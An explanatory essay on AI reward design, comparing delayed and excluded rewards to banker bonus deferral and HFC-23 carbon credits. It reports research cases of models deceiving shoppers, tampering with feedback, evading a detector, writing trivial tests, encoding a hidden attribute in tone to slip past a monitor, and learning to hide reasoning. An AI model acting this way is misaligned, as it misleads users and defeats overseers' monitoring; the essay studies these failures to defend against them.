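The Prudential Regulation Authority justified the four-year minimum with its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to appear. In recent years, banks discovered about 70% of them within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. Paying the bonus in equal annual instalments weakens the protection, because after three years the bank has only £117,000 of the £1 million left to withhold, while more than half of the bad outcomes are still undiscovered. The regulators rely on clawback and frozen payments to deal with outcomes discovered later. They also wanted UK rules closer to those of other countries.

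### Did deferral reduce risk?

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the UK's 2010 pay code for banks. They measured systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution will spread through the financial system. After 2010, the contribution to this risk rose for both banks and other companies in the UK, but it rose less for banks. More chief executives also left UK banks without being forced out. A Bank of England working paper, *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, cites the result as a decrease in banks' contribution, which is true only relative to the other companies.

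This is the best direct evidence that the rules worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deferral. The code changed several features of pay at once, and Yerramilli (2025) notes that its effects are hard to separate from those of other events around its introduction. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, tried to separate the effects of deferral and bonus caps by fitting a model to data on 85 US banks, rather than by observing banks that changed their rules. In their simulations, deferral made no material difference to risk-taking at any of the banks, while a cap on bonuses reduced the volatility of earnings by up to 22% on average.

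Hoffmann and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. Shareholders design bankers' pay, and if they expect the government to rescue the bank, they may want it to take large risks. When the law delays bonuses, shareholders can change salaries or the size of the bonus to restore the incentive. Deferral makes every bonus scheme more expensive, so it reduces risk only if it raises the cost of motivating risky behaviour more than the cost of motivating prudent behaviour. In the model, this reliably happens only when the delay is moderate and the bankers have well-paid alternatives elsewhere. A sufficiently long delay always backfires. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend first making shareholders put more of their own money at risk, then using moderate deferral as a supplement.

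Delaying a payment may also move the incentive to the new payment date. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2018), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, examined chief executives whose shares and options were due to vest in a given quarter. An executive who can soon sell shares gains from a high price that quarter, and cutting investment raises current profit. When the amount due to vest was one standard deviation larger, annual growth in spending on research and capital equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies also issued more positive earnings guidance in those quarters. These findings fit the concern about delayed payment, but they don't prove that shareholders lost money, because some of the cancelled investments may have been poor ones.

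### When waiting helps

Delay improves a reward only if the manipulated part of the score fades faster than the real part. Suppose manipulation adds 2 points to a user's rating of an assistant and this effect halves every week, while real work adds a steady 1 point. After one week the two effects are equal, and after two weeks manipulation adds only half a point.

| Weeks before the rating | Added by manipulation | Added by real work |
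|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 |

The two are equal after exactly one week, and from the second week onwards manipulation pays less. In general, let manipulation initially add $M$ and real work add $Q$, with $M$ greater than $Q$, and let $h_M$ and $h_Q$ be the times in which each effect halves. If $h_M$ is shorter than $h_Q$, real work pays more once the delay exceeds

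$$t=\frac{\log_2(M/Q)}{1/h_M-1/h_Q}$$

If the effect of real work is steady, $1/h_Q$ is zero, and the necessary delay is one week, as in the example. If the value of real work halves every two weeks, the necessary delay is two weeks. If it halves every half week, no delay is long enough, because the ratio of manipulation to real work doubles each week. For example, a correct answer about which train to catch may be worthless by tomorrow, while a user who enjoyed some flattery still likes the assistant.

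Giving the reward in parts over time weakens the effect, because the early parts include the manipulation at full strength. If the reward in the example is the sum of weekly ratings that start immediately, manipulation totals 3.5 after three ratings and real work totals 3. After the fourth rating, real work is ahead by 4 to 3.75.

New evidence makes a manipulated score fade, and time alone may not bring any. In the fire example, a reader who later sees the full report will discover that the second summary left out the sprinklers. But a model grader that scores the same summary a month later will give it the same undeserved points, apart from noise. Some manipulation doesn't fade even when people have plenty of experience to judge by. Bob, who came to believe conspiracy theories after seeing them, would rate the system higher after a month than on the first day.

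A policy can also combine real work with manipulation. If four replies do the same real work and one also manipulates the user, delaying the reward by two weeks cuts that reply's lead from 2 points to 0.5 but leaves its group-relative advantage unchanged. The delay helps when some replies manipulate instead of doing the work, or when the manipulation's remaining effect on the reward is small compared with ordinary noise.

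Training can also produce manipulation whose effect fades more slowly. A second trick might add 1.2 points and lose 5% of its effect each week. It earns less than the first trick when ratings are immediate, but after four weeks it still adds 0.98 points, compared with 0.125 for the first trick and 1 for real work. A developer who rewards an assistant for keeping users satisfied for a month may therefore remove simple flattery but encourage emotional dependence.

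### Ratings after the consequences

A policy can mislead raters about the consequences of its advice, so in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected feedback after those consequences had become visible. In their main experiment, a chatbot helped a shopper choose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of all the features, but the shopper had to ask about them. If the shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, an honest answer would lose the sale.

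They defined the shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduced the score. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shoppers and raters, and it also simulated the consequences of each purchase. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. They tested three versions of the feedback:

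- *Immediate feedback*: the simulated rater judges the conversation before learning how the purchase turned out.
- *Partial hindsight*: the rater first learns a limited amount about the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
- *Oracle hindsight*: the rater first learns everything relevant about the outcome.

Training on immediate feedback made the simulated shoppers more satisfied but steadily reduced their true utility, which ended below zero for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with partial hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility, and the resulting chatbot told the shopper that no option had 8K resolution. The same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and advised students on courses.

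Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a menu and read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance. Participants rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

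| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The differences in the other three rows are large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and a single fact they learned afterwards settled whether the purchase was a success. Advice about a career or an illness rarely has such a clear outcome.

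The method avoids waiting by having a model simulate the outcome, but the simulated outcome is also an estimate. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to distort its answers, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation and so its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. Hiding the conversation stops the chatbot from influencing the simulator directly, but the shopper's decision depends on the conversation, and the simulated outcome depends on the decision. If the simulator wrongly predicts that expensive televisions always satisfy people, the chatbot can get a higher reward by steering shoppers towards them. The rater also still remembers the conversation, so a persuasive chatbot may influence the rating directly.

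These problems were small in the shopping task, where the simulator could look up whether a product had the required feature. The problems would be larger if the simulator had to predict how a patient will feel in a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulation. They didn't test how much the results would change if the simulator made systematic errors about particular choices.

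### The costs of waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they slow training down. If the rewards for each of the 10,400 steps in R1-Zero's run had taken a day to arrive, the run would have taken more than 28 years. Developers can collect many outcomes at once and make fewer, larger updates, but the policy then goes through fewer rounds of trial and error.

Later outcomes also depend on more than the reply being evaluated. Suppose a user has 20 conversations with an assistant in a month and then gives a single rating. A good reply in one conversation raises the rating by 1 point, and each of the other 19 conversations shifts it at random with a standard deviation of 1. Together, those 19 add noise with a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. To estimate the reply's effect with a standard error of half a point, a developer would need 76 ratings, compared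 with 4 if only one other conversation affected each rating.

If developers keep training while they wait for rewards, the replies being rewarded will have come from an outdated policy. A standard correction weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. These ratios quickly become extreme. If every token in a 1,000-token reply has become 1% more likely, the whole reply has become about 21,000 times more likely. The clipping rule limits the effect of such ratios, but this also limits what the policy can learn from old replies.

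While the delayed reward is pending, the policy may adopt the behaviour that the reward was supposed to prevent. After six rounds of training, most of the fire summaries in the earlier calculation falsely claimed full coverage. A correction that arrived then would have been accurate about the first round's summaries, but too late to stop the claim from becoming routine.

### Anticipating a reward and learning from one

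A deferred bonus can change a banker's behaviour as soon as the bank announces it, years before any payment. Clawback may work even if no bank ever uses it, because the banker can anticipate an investigation and avoid the risk. A policy's parameters, however, change only when the training algorithm applies an update, so a reward that the developer plans to give next month has no effect on them until an update uses it.

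Because the policy does not anticipate its rewards, developers can delay them without having to make up for the delay. Bankers, by contrast, value later payments less than immediate ones and may demand higher salaries in return, or leave. In training, a reward that arrives after a month produces an update as large as one that arrives after a minute, unless the developers discount it or correct for the outdated policy.

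Recovery after payment is harder to copy in training. A bank can take back £100,000 and leave the banker with exactly that much less. A developer who discovers that a reply didn't deserve its reward can train on it again with a negative reward, but this doesn't return the policy to its former state. Later updates started from parameters that the first reward had already changed, and the policy used those parameters to write its later replies. Going back to a saved copy from before the mistake and retraining with the corrected reward is cleaner, but it requires repeating all the training since then. Announcing a penalty after training has ended doesn't change the parameters.

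A reward-seeking model, which adjusts its behaviour to what it believes a grader rewards, might be more like the banker. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have discussed whether such models would respond to *distant incentives*, such as a reward given long after the action. If a model expected developers to recheck today's work in a year and train on the results, it might avoid cheating now, even where nobody can yet detect it.

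Ordinary training gives little indication of whether a model would do this. Suppose a coding model has always received its rewards within minutes. It may have learned to do whatever the current grader rewards, or whatever will eventually bring the most reward. Both habits would have produced the same replies throughout training. They would produce different replies only when the immediate score conflicts with the score the model expects later. Højmark and colleagues changed what their models believed a grader would reward, but not when the reward would arrive, so the large grader gaps they found don't establish which habit the models had learned.

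Responding to distant incentives would also have a serious drawback, because people other than the developers could offer them. Someone who expected to obtain the model's parameters later could promise to reward it for sabotaging its present work. The model would have to learn of the promise and believe it, which may be unlikely, but its behaviour would no longer depend only on rewards that the developers control. Training on delayed outcomes might encourage models to respond to distant incentives, since a model that aims for the eventual reward will do better in such training than one that aims for a good first impression. That is one argument for limiting how far ahead a policy is optimised.

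## Excluding what the policy can influence

Designers can exclude from the reward the quantity that the policy can influence, whereas delayed and corrected rewards still include it. The European Union similarly excluded a type of carbon credit in 2013, after limits on the credits had failed to stop factories from producing waste to earn them.

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, industrialised countries could buy credits from projects that reduced greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries. Each credit represented a reduction equivalent to one tonne of carbon dioxide and let the buyer emit a tonne elsewhere.

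The largest source of credits was factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for polymers. Making HCFC-22 also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, and the scheme counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011), 19 projects that destroyed HFC-23 had received 288 million credits by May 2011, about half of the scheme's total.

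The scheme assumed that the factories would otherwise have released the gas. Within certain limits, a factory therefore earned

$$\text{credits}=11{,}700\times H\times w$$

where $H$ is its output of HCFC-22 in tonnes and $w$ is the waste rate, the tonnes of HFC-23 it generates (and then destroys) per tonne of HCFC-22. A factory could raise its estimated baseline by making more HCFC-22 or by running the process less cleanly.

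Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, with HFC-23 as a waste product at a rate of 3%. It destroys the 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 3.51 million credits, worth $24.6 million at $7 each, which is close to the 2011 market price. The UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001*, a note from the UN climate body's panel on crediting methods, gives cost estimates that imply about $8 million to build an incinerator at this factory and $235,000 a year to run it. If the factory improved its process to reduce the waste rate to 1.4%, it would lose about $13 million a year in credits.

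### The limits tried first

The scheme's designers had anticipated part of this problem. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate that counted was capped at 3% or the factory's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) compares periods when factories could and couldn't claim credits. The factories generated significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and their HCFC-22 output seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the crediting method, draws on the factories' own reports. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of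 the next crediting year. According to the UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, twelve factories stopped at the limit.

The waste rates fit the same explanation. Most factories kept theirs at or just above the highest rate that counted, although the rates had varied much more before the scheme. Two factories had much lower waste rates in reporting periods when they couldn't earn any credits because they had already reached the year's production limit. One of them, in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1% over five months, compared with 1.64% in its best year before the scheme.

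Two factories are a small sample, and waste rates also depend on the catalyst's age and how close to capacity a factory runs. But the Changshu factory's output was normal at the time, so a change in capacity use is an unlikely explanation. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015), a study of a related UN scheme, found that every such project in Russia had increased the waste gas it generated.

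The limits failed because they still paid for every increase up to the maximum, as Medicare's growth limit does. They were also based on past performance, which was worse than the factories could achieve. But they sometimes erred in the other direction, since some factories earned no credits for gas they destroyed above the limits.

### What the exclusion cost

The UN scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* went further by banning credits from HFC-23 projects in the EU's emissions trading system from 1 January 2013, except for a four-month period in which companies could use them to settle their 2012 emissions. The Commission argued that the credits encouraged factories to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed, and HCFC-22 is a greenhouse gas that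 also damages the ozone layer.

Without credits, a factory has no reason to raise its waste rate. It has some reason to lower the rate, because producing HFC-23 wastes fluorine. But the factory is also no longer paid to destroy the gas. If no other buyer pays for the destruction and no law requires it, the factory in the example can save $235,000 a year by switching off its incinerator.

The table shows possible results for this factory, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year, if buyers use every credit to emit more. It excludes emissions of HCFC-22.

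| | Factory's HFC-23 emissions | Extra emissions by credit buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits, waste rate of 3%, incinerator on | About 0 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| No credits, waste rate of 3%, incinerator off | 3.51 | 0 | 3.51 |
| No credits, waste rate of 1.1%, incinerator off | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |
| No credits, incinerator on | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |

On these assumptions, exclusion never raises total emissions, and it lowers them if the factory runs more cleanly. But it forgoes a reduction of 1.29 million tonnes, the difference between the last two rows, which the factory could have made for very little money. The Commission expected factories to keep destroying the gas because they had earned enough from past credits to pay for it. But a factory keeps those earnings whether or not it destroys the gas, so being able to afford destruction doesn't explain why it would continue.

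Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, explains why a threat to withhold credits may not be believable. In his model, a developer decides whether to build a polluting factory, and the scheme's board then decides whether to give the developer credits for cleaning up. The board would prefer that nobody built the factory, but once it exists, refusing credits means that it releases its gas, so the board grants them. The developer expects this and builds. The model omits the emissions that credits permit elsewhere, which give the board a reason to refuse. Calel suggests either finding a way to commit the board to refusing or paying for the clean-up directly from an international fund. In the example, direct payment would cost $235,000 a year instead of $24.6 million.

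AI developers don't face this commitment problem in ordinary training, since the policy doesn't anticipate its rewards. They do face the loss of incentive, because training stops improving whatever they leave out unless something else in the reward improves it too. They can leave out ratings of an action that the action itself might have corrupted, the later effects of an action, or some of the material that a grader would otherwise read.

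### Rating an action the policy didn't take

Tampering with feedback pays when the corrupted rating is credited to the action that corrupted it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection. Counterfactual rewards require a simulation of the feedback people would have given, but decoupled approval uses real feedback:

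1. The policy draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. A supervisor rates the other, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The update uses the recorded rating to change the probability of the rated action.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to do its work, which the supervisor rates 1, or to press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the system records. Under decoupled approval, the policy presses the button half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is rating, so the recorded ratings for both actions rise by 5 on average.

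| Action | Supervisor's rating | Average recorded rating, ordinary training | Average recorded rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pressing the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours the button by nine points. Decoupled approval favours the work by one point, just as the supervisor does. In general, if $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's rating of action $k$ in situation $s$ and $c$ is the corruption, the expected update is

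$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make $k$ more likely. The corruption depends only on the action carried out, which is independent of $k$, so the average of the corruption times the gradient is the product of their averages. The gradient averages zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the last term disappears. The corruption still adds noise. In the example, recorded ratings jump by 10 points at random, so the policy learns a one-point difference more slowly.

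The proof assumes that an action raises or lowers all ratings equally. Suppose instead that pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button. If the policy presses it with probability $p$, the button's average recorded rating is $10p$, which exceeds the rating for work once $p$ is above 10%. An assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is helpful would have this kind of effect. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and suspect that the method may still avoid them if they are rare enough.

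Tests of the method used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving a block. The table gives results for agents trained to collect small apples and then open a door to a large one. The agents in the three middle rows learned only from the supervisor's approval of individual actions.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
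|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough rate for accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that considers only the approval of its next action doesn't seek out the blocks, but it tampers with them when it happens to pass. Decoupling then reduced tampering to about the accidental rate. Uesato and colleagues also tried ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector. That agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

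The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. People couldn't give that much feedback, and they would find it harder to rate actions whose results they never see.

Decoupling also doesn't correct a supervisor's ordinary mistakes. If a grader rates the second fire summary, its closing line adds three undeserved points whether or not the policy sends the summary to anyone.

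### Giving no credit for later effects

An agent can also set up a reward hack in one step and benefit from it in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive by changing what each action gets credit for:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) keeps the immediate reward, $r^I_i$, but replaces all later rewards with $r^A_i$, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what follows the action.

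In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole task, and the program's reward depended on passing them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 in the first step, and the program then earns 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the tests with the reward from both steps, which is 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA credits them with only the first step's reward, which is 1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to make its tests easier.

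Ten runs of each method gave results that matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and got high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got lower rewards and wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, and this instruction may have affected what it learned.

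In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Conventional training led the model to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that debt was very low compared with income. For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that there was very little money to spare. Changing only the nationality changed the conventionally trained model's decisions but not the MONA model's. The MONA model's score was about the highest possible without using nationality.

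The monitor probably didn't cause the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used tone. They suggest the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can collect a second reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed to plan over more steps to complete the task at all.

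### Plans that an overseer can't foresee

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task where approval was based on how a fixed copy of the model scored when it finished the task. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone. Asking better forecasters for approval may not help either. If traders in a prediction market notice the hidden code, they will correctly forecast a high reward, and the policy will get credit for using the code.

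MONA conflicts with the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues, who improved ratings by showing raters the consequences. Hindsight works well when the outcome is hard to fake, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. MONA is more useful when an agent can make the outcome look good.

The drawback is that a policy can't learn good plans from their results. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 5 points later. Ordinary training with no discount credits it with 4. An overseer who sees no use for it gives it an approval of 0, so MONA credits it with −1 and makes it less likely. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a mistake, and only later understood that it was brilliant. MONA would have had trouble finding that move, because no human overseer would have approved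 it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so there was no hack to guard against, and MONA would have hurt performance without any benefit. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think the risks it addresses are still limited.

It also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge, because a model has many ways to hack within a long reply that counts as one step.

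### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written *chain of thought* before answering. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders don't see this text during reinforcement learning.

If a grader read the reasoning and gave a low score whenever it contained a plan to cheat, the policy could improve its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct reward for leaving the plan out. It also stops the policy from using its reasoning to persuade the grader that a wrong answer is right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning hidden from the grader may reveal things that training has taught a model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

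Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI reported that graders had read whole transcripts, including the reasoning, in some of the training for its recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

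OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour such as deception. It found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of OpenAI's leading models didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI was studying its own models, and monitorability could have fallen on particular tasks even if the average barely changed.

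### Can monitoring replace the reward?

A common objection is that exclusion removes from the reward the quantities that matter most. The chain of thought may contain the only evidence that a correct answer came from cheating, and a grader without access to it will give the answer full reward. The usual reply is that developers can still monitor what they exclude. If a monitor flags suspicious reasoning, the developer can block the answer, replace it or examine it more closely.

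This reply works when developers only need to measure a quantity, but not when they need training to improve it. A meter on a factory's chimney would show how much HFC-23 the factory releases, but would not destroy any. In the medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubrics didn't limit length, and the average response nearly tripled in length. Measuring length would have revealed the problem, but the developers would still have had to change the reward or stop training to prevent it.

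Monitoring can also bring back the pressure that exclusion removed if developers use it to discard flagged replies before an update. The policy then learns only from replies whose reasoning passed the monitor, including those that successfully hid a plan. Blocking an answer after training doesn't create this pressure because it doesn't change the policy.

### When an excluded quantity still affects the reward

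Training can still change a quantity that no grader sees. Suppose a policy takes a forbidden shortcut in every reply and admits this in its reasoning half the time. It also admits the shortcut in its answer 60% of the time when it has done so in its reasoning, but only 10% of the time when it hasn't. The grader sees only the answer and gives 0 if it contains an admission and 1 if not. Replies with an admission in the reasoning then earn 0.4 on average, and those without one earn 0.9. Since training gives every token in a reply the same advantage, it makes admissions in the reasoning less common.

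In a simple model of training, an update multiplies each reply's probability by $1+\eta(r-\bar r)$, where $r$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is the size of the update. The average of any feature $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[x]=\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(x,r)$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.125, so an update with $\eta=1$ reduces the share of honest reasoning from 50% to 37.5%. Leaving a feature out of the reward protects it only if the feature doesn't vary with the remaining rewards.

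The same thing can happen when a rule ties an excluded quantity to one that is still rewarded. Some factories had newer HCFC-22 production lines that couldn't earn credits. The UNFCCC's panel examined a proposal to let a factory claim credits at a waste rate of 1.2% instead of 1.0% if it also destroyed enough HFC-23 from those lines. For a factory making 30,000 tonnes on its credited lines, the higher rate would bring 702,000 extra credits. Suppose it also had an uncredited line that made 2,000 tonnes with a waste rate of 2%. Destroying that line's waste would prevent emissions equivalent to 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, too little to qualify. The factory could qualify by raising the line's waste rate to 3%. (The UNFCCC note says 2.5%, but that gives only 585,000 tonnes.) To reduce this incentive, the panel proposed a minimum size for the uncredited production.

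Developers can look for a similar connection in training by having a monitor score the hidden reasoning, keeping those scores out of the update, and comparing them with the rewards. If replies with open reasoning consistently get lower rewards, training is pushing the policy to conceal its reasoning, and the developers need to change how the grader treats the answers.
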